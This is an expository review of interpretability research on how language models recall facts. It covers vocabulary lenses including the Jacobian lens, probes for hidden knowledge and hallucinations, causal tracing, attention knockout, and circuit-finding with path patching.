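Information that a model uses may be readable before it has any effect. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models which continent a country is in. They found a direction in the models' internal states that distinguishes a request about Kenya from one about China, and excluded from it the directions that encode the continents. They then deleted or reversed this direction at different layers and compared the effects with those of random changes of the same size. In a Qwen model, the requested country was readable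 in early layers, but changing the direction began to affect the answer only later, while information about the continent was still forming. In a related test with two countries in one question, Llama had no sustained range of layers in which changing the request had an effect.

### The logit lens

The simplest vocabulary projection is the logit lens, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, credit to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. It treats the vector at layer $\ell$ as if it were the final one:

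$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This ranks all tokens after every layer, so a researcher can track how "Paris" rises in rank from layer to layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the same projection also works on weights. When applied to the value vector of a single MLP neuron, it lists the tokens that the neuron promotes.

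The logit lens assumes that the model represents a word along the same direction at every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network but often false earlier. For example, suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers, which its unembedding uses as the scores for "Paris" and "Rome", in that order. If later layers swap the two numbers, an early vector of (0, 1) becomes (1, 0), and the model answers "Paris". The logit lens, applied to the early vector, gives "Rome".

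*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites earlier work reporting that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. If "Paris" does not appear in the logit lens's output at an early layer, the vector may still encode the fact in another form.

Names that span several tokens are also difficult to score, because the lens ranks tokens one at a time. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses the best rank among the first tokens of a name's content words, ignoring generic words such as "University". It also drops tokens that two competing names share, because a high rank for "New" could otherwise count as evidence for both New York and New Delhi.

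### The tuned lens and Patchscopes

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, try to correct for the change in representation between layers. For each layer they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and apply the unembedding to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. They train the lens to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In the two-number example, training would produce an $A_\ell$ that swaps the numbers.

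With this training goal, the lens can learn to predict the output from any clue in an early vector, even if the model has not yet computed the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found this when they compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt led the model first to Mars and then to its colour. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In roughly the first third of the network, the trained matrix left the vectors almost unchanged, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

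Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to describe an activation in words. The experimenter copies a vector from one prompt into a placeholder in a second prompt and lets the model continue. The second prompt might list several names, each followed by a short description, and end with the placeholder. Given the vector from "Tower", the model might write "landmark in Paris, France". The method can produce whole phrases and give sensible results in early layers, where the logit lens fails.

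Its weakness is that the rest of the network processes the copied vector and may add facts to it. The model could write "Paris" even if the vector identified only the Eiffel Tower, because later layers could look up the city during the second run. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that methods of this kind can produce descriptions with no basis in the activation.

### The Jacobian lens

In the same paper, from July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens. Where the tuned lens learns a matrix that predicts the output, the Jacobian lens measures how a change in an early vector affects the final one. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the earlier vector changes. The lens uses an average,

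$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over many texts, over positions $t$ in each text, and over the positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The default version uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. The reading is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ is the matrix that swaps the numbers, so the lens correctly gives "Paris". If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Because of the averaging, the lens lists words that an activation tends to make the model produce now or later, across many contexts. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier used averaged Jacobians to build a separate linear map for each factual relation, such as one for "plays the instrument" that takes Miles Davis to "trumpet".

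Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts to compare the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. How well a lens predicts the output is therefore a poor guide to how well it recovers intermediate steps.

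The researchers also tested whether the model uses the directions that the lens finds. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" makes "spider" appear in the readings. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's vectors and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. The model therefore seems to find the animal first, and the swaps don't seem to work only because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

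The same paper gives evidence that probes pick up information with little influence on the answer. For each intermediate concept, the researchers built a simple probe direction from average activations and split it into a part that 25 lens directions could reconstruct, which explained about 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part produced the predicted answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the larger remainder did so on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers held the lens directions at their original values so that later layers couldn't restore the concept there.

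A reading from the Jacobian lens doesn't establish that the model uses that information for its task either. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" in the model's internal state changed the answer when the question was about the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to do so.

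It is less clear how much recalling simple facts depends on these directions. Anthropic's summary of the work lists it among the abilities that don't involve them. In the paper, removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a band of layers, hardly affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But it lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce its own answers, to well below those of the smaller Haiku model. The contrast resembles the gap between multiple-choice and open questions on WikiProfile, though MMLU and TriviaQA also differ in content. Swapping one subject for another, such as France for China, redirected the answers to simple questions in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

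The lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens can't decode them. This is a serious gap for the study of facts, because a model starts to identify which entity a prompt is about in its early layers.

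Other researchers have begun to use and modify the method. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the standard way of fitting the lens failed on models that run the same layers repeatedly, and that choosing a different target for the Jacobian fixed the problem. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight groups and fits a Jacobian to each, instead of using one average Jacobian for all of them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how often words related to falsity appear in the lens's readings, to check whether a model internally treats a statement in its prompt as untrue. It found no sign of this, but a low count could also mean that the lens missed the signal.

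### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models hold facts that they fail to express. They define knowledge by ranking. For one question, they form every possible pair of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect answer. The model's knowledge $K$, relative to some method of scoring answers, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

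$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An external scoring method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method's average $K$ exceeds that of every external method by a statistically significant margin.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives scores from Gemma 2 9B. "Generation" is the probability that the model produces the answer, and "P(True)" is the probability that it outputs "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct.

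| Answer | Correct | Generation | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and the probe ranks all of them correctly. P(True) ranks five correctly, because a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count as correct. But the probe scores both correct answers below 0.5, so it would have rejected them if used as a true-or-false classifier.

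The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe, a linear classifier trained on other questions, gave a higher $K$ than all three external methods for every model and relation. On average, $K$ was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external method, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

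In 7.2 percent of questions, the probe ranked every pair correctly even though none of the 1,000 samples was right and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent. The probe's practical value is limited because it cannot choose an answer that was never sampled. Using it to choose among the samples raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have been 32 percent if the samples had always included the correct answer.

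One reply is that the right context might bring out the same facts. The definition requires the probe to beat every external method, but an experiment can include only a few, so the gap may depend partly on which prompts the researchers tried. P(True) did better than generation probability in every setting and accounts for Llama's small gap, so asking the model about an answer in a different way already recovered much of what seemed hidden. Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking helps models recall many encoded facts also supports this reply. The reply is compatible with the activations containing the information. Showing that it covers the remaining cases would require finding contexts that elicit those answers without giving them away.

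The probe also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled answers about the same four relations, while the external methods were not. Training P(True) on the same answers would show how much of the gap is due to the activations themselves.

### Recall and truth

Several groups have proposed using probes to catch hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that these probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. A model that has learned to associate Barack Obama with Chicago may draw on that association when it wrongly answers that he was born there. For an obscure person, it may produce a plausible city without recalling anything about them.

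Cheang and colleagues separated these cases by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

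They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
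| Probe on the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row is a baseline that uses no activations, only the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. It detects unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe, so much of a probe's apparent ability to detect truth could come from recognizing famous subjects.

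The contrast results partly from how the errors were labelled. The researchers chose associated errors for their strong dependence on attention to the subject, so, as they acknowledge, it is unsurprising that the attention patterns resemble those of correct recall. Interventions on the subject's and last token's vectors, which they treat as independent support, are only partly independent because information from the subject reaches the last token through the same attention.

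Activations may still contain some information about truth, since the best probes do better than chance on associated errors. The results are also compatible with hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it. Their method compares answers to the same question, so a probe that responded only to the subject's fame would score every answer equally and couldn't rank correct answers above wrong ones.

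A probe presented as a truth detector will look reliable on a test set made up mostly of unassociated errors, but it will miss many false answers about well-known people and places. Associated errors were 16 percent of all errors in the Llama data and about 29 percent among the most popular subjects. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection scores separately for the two kinds of error. Refusal training had the same weakness. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind but only 28 percent of those that led to associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had answered correctly.

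## Replacing activations to test what recall depends on

A probe or a lens can show that the vector at "Tower" contains the city. To find out whether the model's answer depends on that vector, an experimenter has to change the vector and see whether the answer changes. Most such experiments on factual recall use some form of activation patching. The best-known form is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

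### One fact, three runs

To trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the experimenter runs the model three times on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter stores the vector at every position after every layer and notes the probability of "Paris", say 0.60.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark is meant, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.05.
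3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but replaces one vector, for example the one at "Tower" after layer 15, with its stored value from the clean run. The remaining layers compute from this mixture of clean and noisy vectors, and the probability rises to 0.35.

The total effect of the corruption is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The indirect effect of the restored vector is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30, so restoring this one vector reverses about 55 percent of the total effect.

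The experimenter then repeats the third run for each combination of token position and layer, which takes 480 runs for a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model. The resulting grid of indirect effects is the causal trace of the fact.

### The peak at the end of the subject's name

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completed correctly, repeating each trace with ten samples of noise. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

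Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, after layer 15, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. (In the paper's appendix, the probability after restoration at this peak is 15.0 percent, which would make the effect 6.5 points.) The effect also peaked in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model's output is computed from there.

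To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, the researchers restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Doing this for a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

To test the role of the MLPs more directly, the researchers again restored a clean vector at the subject, but froze the MLPs at that position to their values from the corrupted run. Vectors restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of it. A clean vector in a low layer therefore helps only if the MLPs above it can process it, and by the higher layers the MLPs have already done that processing. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between layers. This is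 better evidence for the role of the MLPs than the peak alone, because it tests whether the restored vector has its effect through them as well as where restoring it helps.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recognize the subject at its last token and add remembered properties to the vector there, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well.

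Individual traces did not always fit the average. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. In a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which suggests that the model's answer was a guess based on the French title.

### Restoring and removing

Causal tracing restores clean vectors in a damaged run, so it tests whether a vector is sufficient for the answer, but not whether it is necessary. The difference is large when the model has two redundant paths to the answer, as in this invented example:

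| Working paths | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 |
| B only | 0.57 |
| A only | 0.56 |
| neither | 0.05 |

Removing both path A and path B from the intact model lowers the score by 0.55, but removing only A lowers it by 0.03 and removing only B lowers it by 0.04, so each path looks unnecessary. In the damaged model, restoring only A raises the score by 0.51 and restoring only B raises it by 0.52, so each path seems to account for nearly the whole effect.

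### Noise, metric and window size

Causal tracing also involves choices that can change where a fact appears to be stored. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied three of these choices and repeated the tracing of GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of prompts whose subjects had the same number of tokens, so that they could corrupt a prompt by replacing its subject (the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example) instead of adding noise.

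Restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, it was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are false, and for some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak. Part of the difference may arise because noise removes more information. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous European landmark, which noise removes. After noise, the measured effect of restoring a layer therefore includes the recovery of this shared information as well as what distinguishes Paris from Rome.

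The metric affects which token seems to matter. Besides the probability of "Paris", an experimenter can measure the logit difference, which is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" before the model turns scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the sum for the subject's last token by the sum for its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
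|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Measured by probability, the last token matters most whether the corruption swaps the subject or adds noise. Measured by logit difference, the last token still matters most with swapped subjects, but only by a small margin, and the middle tokens matter more than the last token with noise.

The two metrics disagree because probability is not proportional to the score. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, a logit difference of −6 would give "Paris" a probability of 0.002, a difference of −3 would give 0.047, and a difference of 0 would give 0.5. A vector that raises the difference from −6 to 0 has twice the effect of one that raises it to −3 when measured in logits, but eleven times when measured in probability. Probability therefore exaggerates peaks. It can also miss components that work against the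 correct answer, because once corruption has pushed the probability close to zero, it can hardly fall further. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for these reasons.

Zhang and Nanda also compared restoring several MLP layers together with summing the effects of restoring each layer separately. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. Restoring layers together may keep noisy information from re-entering between them, or the layers may jointly compute something that none of them computes alone. In either case, the MLP peak that Meng and colleagues reported came from restoring ten layers together, and single layers showed only a weak peak. Zhang and Nanda advise researchers to try single layers first.

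They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and only restored clean activations. They did not examine whether the same choices matter as much when an experimenter damages a clean run.

### Blocking attention

A causal trace shows which vectors matter but not how information travels between them. To study this, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The method stops one position from attending to another in a band of layers and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. It removes a connection from an intact run, without adding noise to the subject's tokens, so it tests whether that connection is necessary.

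The results, as Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, summarize them, were that blocking the last position from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by 60 percent. Blocking it from reading the other words in the early layers lowered it by 45 percent. Geva, Bastings and colleagues combined these findings with vocabulary projections into an account of recall in three stages:

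- Subject enrichment: in the lower layers, MLPs add many attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. At "Tower", these might include Paris, iron and 1889.
- Relation propagation: attention carries information from the other words, such as "is in the city of", to the last position.
- Attribute extraction: in the middle and upper layers, attention at the last position picks out the requested attribute, "Paris", from the subject's vector.

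The evidence for enrichment is less direct than the evidence for the connections because it relies on projecting vectors into the vocabulary, which works poorly in early layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that it probably doesn't explain the whole trend. They also point out that information may have crossed between two positions in layers below the blocked ones. A small drop therefore doesn't show that no information passed, though a large one still shows that the connection matters.

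How much MLPs and attention each contribute to recall may vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. The paper blocks each module's output completely, arguing that Meng and colleagues' method does not suppress attention enough to measure its contribution. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found that early attention contributed when they traced Qwen 2.5 with noise, but MLPs still contributed most.

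Both findings can be right. Blocking early attention keeps information about "Eiffel" from reaching the MLPs at "Tower", so it could prevent the correct answer even if the MLPs store the fact. To show that attention weights store the association itself, an experiment would need to leave the model able to combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" into one name.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have learned the fact or may be relying on the Swedish-sounding name. Studies mix these cases when they select prompts only by whether the model answers correctly. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 prompts from the dataset of Meng and colleagues that GPT-2 XL answered correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 prompts, and that 365 prompts concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized.

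Their method, PrISM, builds a separate dataset for each of four kinds of prediction:

- In exact recall, the prediction is correct and appears among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. The subject is well known, and filters find no shortcut that would explain the answer.
- In heuristic recall, the prediction is equally stable, but the subject is an invented person about whom the model can't have learned anything. A filter must identify one shortcut, such as a Korean-sounding name for someone whom the model places in South Korea.
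- In guesswork, the prediction is of the right type, such as a city, but does not recur in enough paraphrases.
- In generic language modelling, the model continues an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia with a word that isn't a fact.

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 examples of each kind in GPT-2 XL and repeated the attention-blocking experiment. The last two columns give the fall in the prediction's probability when the last position could not read the subject or the other words:

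| Kind of prediction | Where the causal trace is strongest | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | middle MLPs at the subject's last token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristic recall | no single decisive place | little or none | 20% |
| Guesswork | late layers at the last position | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | late layers at the last position | 7% | 50% |

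Only exact recall showed the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had found. This supports their hypothesis, since the middle MLPs were decisive only when the model had probably memorized the fact. Results for two Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions. The attention results for exact recall fit the extraction stage well, but the words expressing the relation mattered less than in the original study.

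Saynova and colleagues then combined about equal numbers of exact recalls, heuristic recalls and guesses. The average trace of this mixture again had the peak, although two thirds of the examples came from groups that lack it. They suggest that exact recalls dominate the average because the model gives those answers higher probabilities. An average trace can therefore have a peak even when most answers in the dataset aren't recalled facts. They don't claim that the original result arose this way.

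A small neural network correctly identified the kind of prediction from the trace alone 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

However, the groups differ in more than how the model reached its answer. The exact recalls concern popular subjects, while the heuristic group consists of invented ones. The traces also changed when the researchers selected predictions with higher or lower probabilities within a group, so some of the contrast between groups may reflect the model's confidence. Matching the groups for probability would show how much of the contrast remains. The filters for shortcuts also miss some cases, and the exact recalls for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts in different wordings.

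### One fact, several traced layers

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, rephrasing the prompt should not move the location it finds very far. Benz and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 XL in a July 2026 case study of their exploration tool. They did so because causal tracing is one way to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method for changing a fact in a model's weights.

| Prompt | Traced layer |
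|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the clean vectors at "Tower" are identical in the two prompts at every layer. If both peaks lie at that token, any lookup of the city there happens at the same layer in both prompts, so the difference between layers 16 and 20 must come from how later positions use the vector or from the random noise.

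"Seattle" was among the ten highest-ranked tokens as early as layers 2 and 3 in the Space Needle prompts, probably because the model associates it with "downtown". With another wording, "Seattle" no longer ranked that high so early, but tracing still identified layer 14, so this association does not seem to determine which layer tracing identifies.

These are a few examples, and Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need a deeper study. The traced layers also tended to fall in the same region of the network. When a trace has a broad plateau, a small change in the prompt can move its highest point, so the instability is stronger evidence against singling out one layer than against the middle layers as a whole.

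The subject's last token has proved more stable as a location. In ordinary language models, this is partly because each position can use only the tokens up to that point, so the last token is the first position where the whole name is available. Masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps, don't have this constraint. Each position can use tokens on both sides, so the model could recognize the Eiffel Tower at "Eiffel".

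In June 2026, Park and Jo traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and in ordinary models of matching size, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They added masked tokens after the prompt and measured the probability of the answer's first token at the first mask. To compare models with different levels of confidence, they calculated the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovered:

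$$100 \times \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In the Eiffel Tower example, this gives 100 × 0.30 / 0.55, or 55 percent.

All four models had a peak in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that the paired models gave similar probabilities in the clean run. LLaDA is stronger evidence than Dream that left-to-right reading isn't the only reason for this location. Its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen 2.5 and may have inherited the pattern. The tracing used noise and windows of several layers, both of which can sharpen a peak, but blocking the MLPs also pointed to this location.

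### More than one path through the layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) designed a patching procedure to find which layers a model needs to build a usable vector at the subject. A causal trace doesn't reveal this. They applied the procedure to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 correctly completed prompts per model. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model continues with "German".

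They first find the layer at which processing of the name can stop. Their "lock" operation copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers, so the higher layers can use them but not develop them further. The endpoint is the lowest layer from which the vectors can be copied with the model still answering "German". It is layer 9 in this example. On average, it was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

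The next operation, "isolate", tests which layers below the endpoint are needed. To test layers 4 and 8, the experimenter feeds the name's initial vectors straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. At the layers in between, the name's positions receive vectors from a run about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the answer did not depend on the skipped layers. The search starts from the initial vectors and always takes the longest jump that preserves the answer. For Merkel, a jump to layer 5 failed, but a jump to layer 4 worked. A jump from layer 4 to layer 8 also worked.

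| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the path, counting the initial vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different path when the search may end later | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts needed several layers, and for most of them the search found another set of layers that could also produce the right answer. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could also combine the first layers of one set with the last layers of the other and still get the right answer.

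Further tests examined whether the name's vectors were necessary and sufficient for recall. Replacing those above the endpoint with the Bill Gates version eliminated the correct answer in more than 99 percent of cases in both models. Supplying the finished vectors to the higher layers, while everything below came from the Bill Gates run, failed to restore the correct answer in 44.5 percent of cases in Llama and 56.1 percent in Qwen. The vectors can therefore be necessary without being sufficient, apparently because later positions also read the name from lower layers.

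Hochman and colleagues conclude that thinking of a fact as stored in particular MLP layers is misleading. The finding that recall takes several layers agrees with Meng and colleagues, who had already described information accumulating over the middle MLPs, but it is harder to reconcile with a precise location for each fact. However, a layer's place on a path does not show that it stores the fact. The path's layers contain attention as well as MLPs, and some may only put the name or the answer into a form that other layers can use.

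The researchers state two limits of the search. It takes the longest jump each time instead of trying every combination, so there may be many more paths than it found. It also shows only that the alternative paths can produce the answer during an intervention, not that the model uses them when it processes the prompt normally. They may be remnants of training with no role in ordinary recall.

### States the model would not reach by itself

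An intervention can show how a network recalls facts only if the altered network still works roughly as it normally does. Random noise is the clearest risk because it creates vectors that no token produces. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of abnormal behavior in a smaller GPT-2 model, using a task that doesn't involve stored facts. The model reads that John and Mary went to the office and that John gave a book to someone, and has to supply "Mary". In clean runs, the attention heads that copy the name gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads attended to the other name in the same pattern. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

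Restoring the heads that normally guide this choice fully recovered the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had therefore removed information and also disrupted other parts of the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it may not apply equally to factual recall. They suspect that abnormal inputs could make some tracing results unreliable, and they raise the same concern about ablation.

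Swapping subjects makes the corrupted run natural, because "The Colosseum is in the city of" is an ordinary prompt. The patched run, however, still mixes activations from two prompts. It may have a vector for the Eiffel Tower at the end of the name while the preceding token belongs to "Colosseum", a combination no text would produce. Path patching replaces only what one component passes to another, so it changes less of the network, but it also creates such mixtures.

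Hochman and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the conflicting Bill Gates vectors by repeating the search with the skipped layers filled with the most recent vectors from the path itself. The average length of the main paths hardly changed, from 5.91 to 5.88 layers in Llama and from 7.97 to 7.92 in Qwen. The alternative paths ended later, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama and at 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The researchers suggest that conflicting information forces the model to compute the answer earlier. The number of layers needed for recall therefore looks fairly robust, while the depth of the alternative paths depends on the intervention. Both versions still give layers vectors from the wrong depth, so the check doesn't show whether the jumps themselves make the network behave abnormally.

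Smaller changes can reduce the problem. Wei and colleagues deleted the direction that distinguishes a question about Kenya from one about China by moving the vector only along that direction, to the midpoint between its values for the two questions. If such a change affects the answer more than their random changes of the same size do, general disruption can't fully explain the effect. Even so, the midpoint may be a state that no question produces.

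Wei and colleagues also point out that an effect on the answer does not show what the altered vector was doing. It may have carried the content of the answer, "Africa", or directed later layers to the right fact. When they changed the second kind of information to point to a wrong answer, the model's output generally changed if they intervened in earlier layers, but less so in later ones. Changing the content still affected the output in later layers. Similarly, restoring the vector at "Tower" could bring back "Paris" because the vector contains the city, or because it identifies the landmark that later MLPs should look up. The indirect effect would be high in both cases.

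## Finding the circuit that recalls a fact

Patching can show that a component matters for an answer without showing which other components it works with. Suppose an attention head and a later MLP, both at the token "of", matter for the answer "Paris". Patching the head lowers the score of "Paris" whether the head copies the city or passes on only the landmark's identity, which the MLP then converts into the city. To tell such cases apart, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour.

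### Testing one connection

Path patching can test a single connection because each component's input is a sum that includes the outputs of all earlier components. In the example, the experimenter subtracts the head's clean output from the MLP's input and adds its output from the Colosseum prompt. All other components still receive the head's clean output. If the score of "Paris" drops, the head affects the answer through the MLP. Making the same replacement only in the input to the unembedding measures the head's direct effect.

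According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kevin Wang and colleagues used the method to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized the method to any number of paths. The circuit was for indirect object identification (IOI), the task in which the model must work out that John gave the book to Mary. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the version of the method used for IOI treated MLPs as part of the connections between attention heads. That version therefore could not separate the two accounts of "Paris" above, since studying facts requires treating MLPs as separate components.

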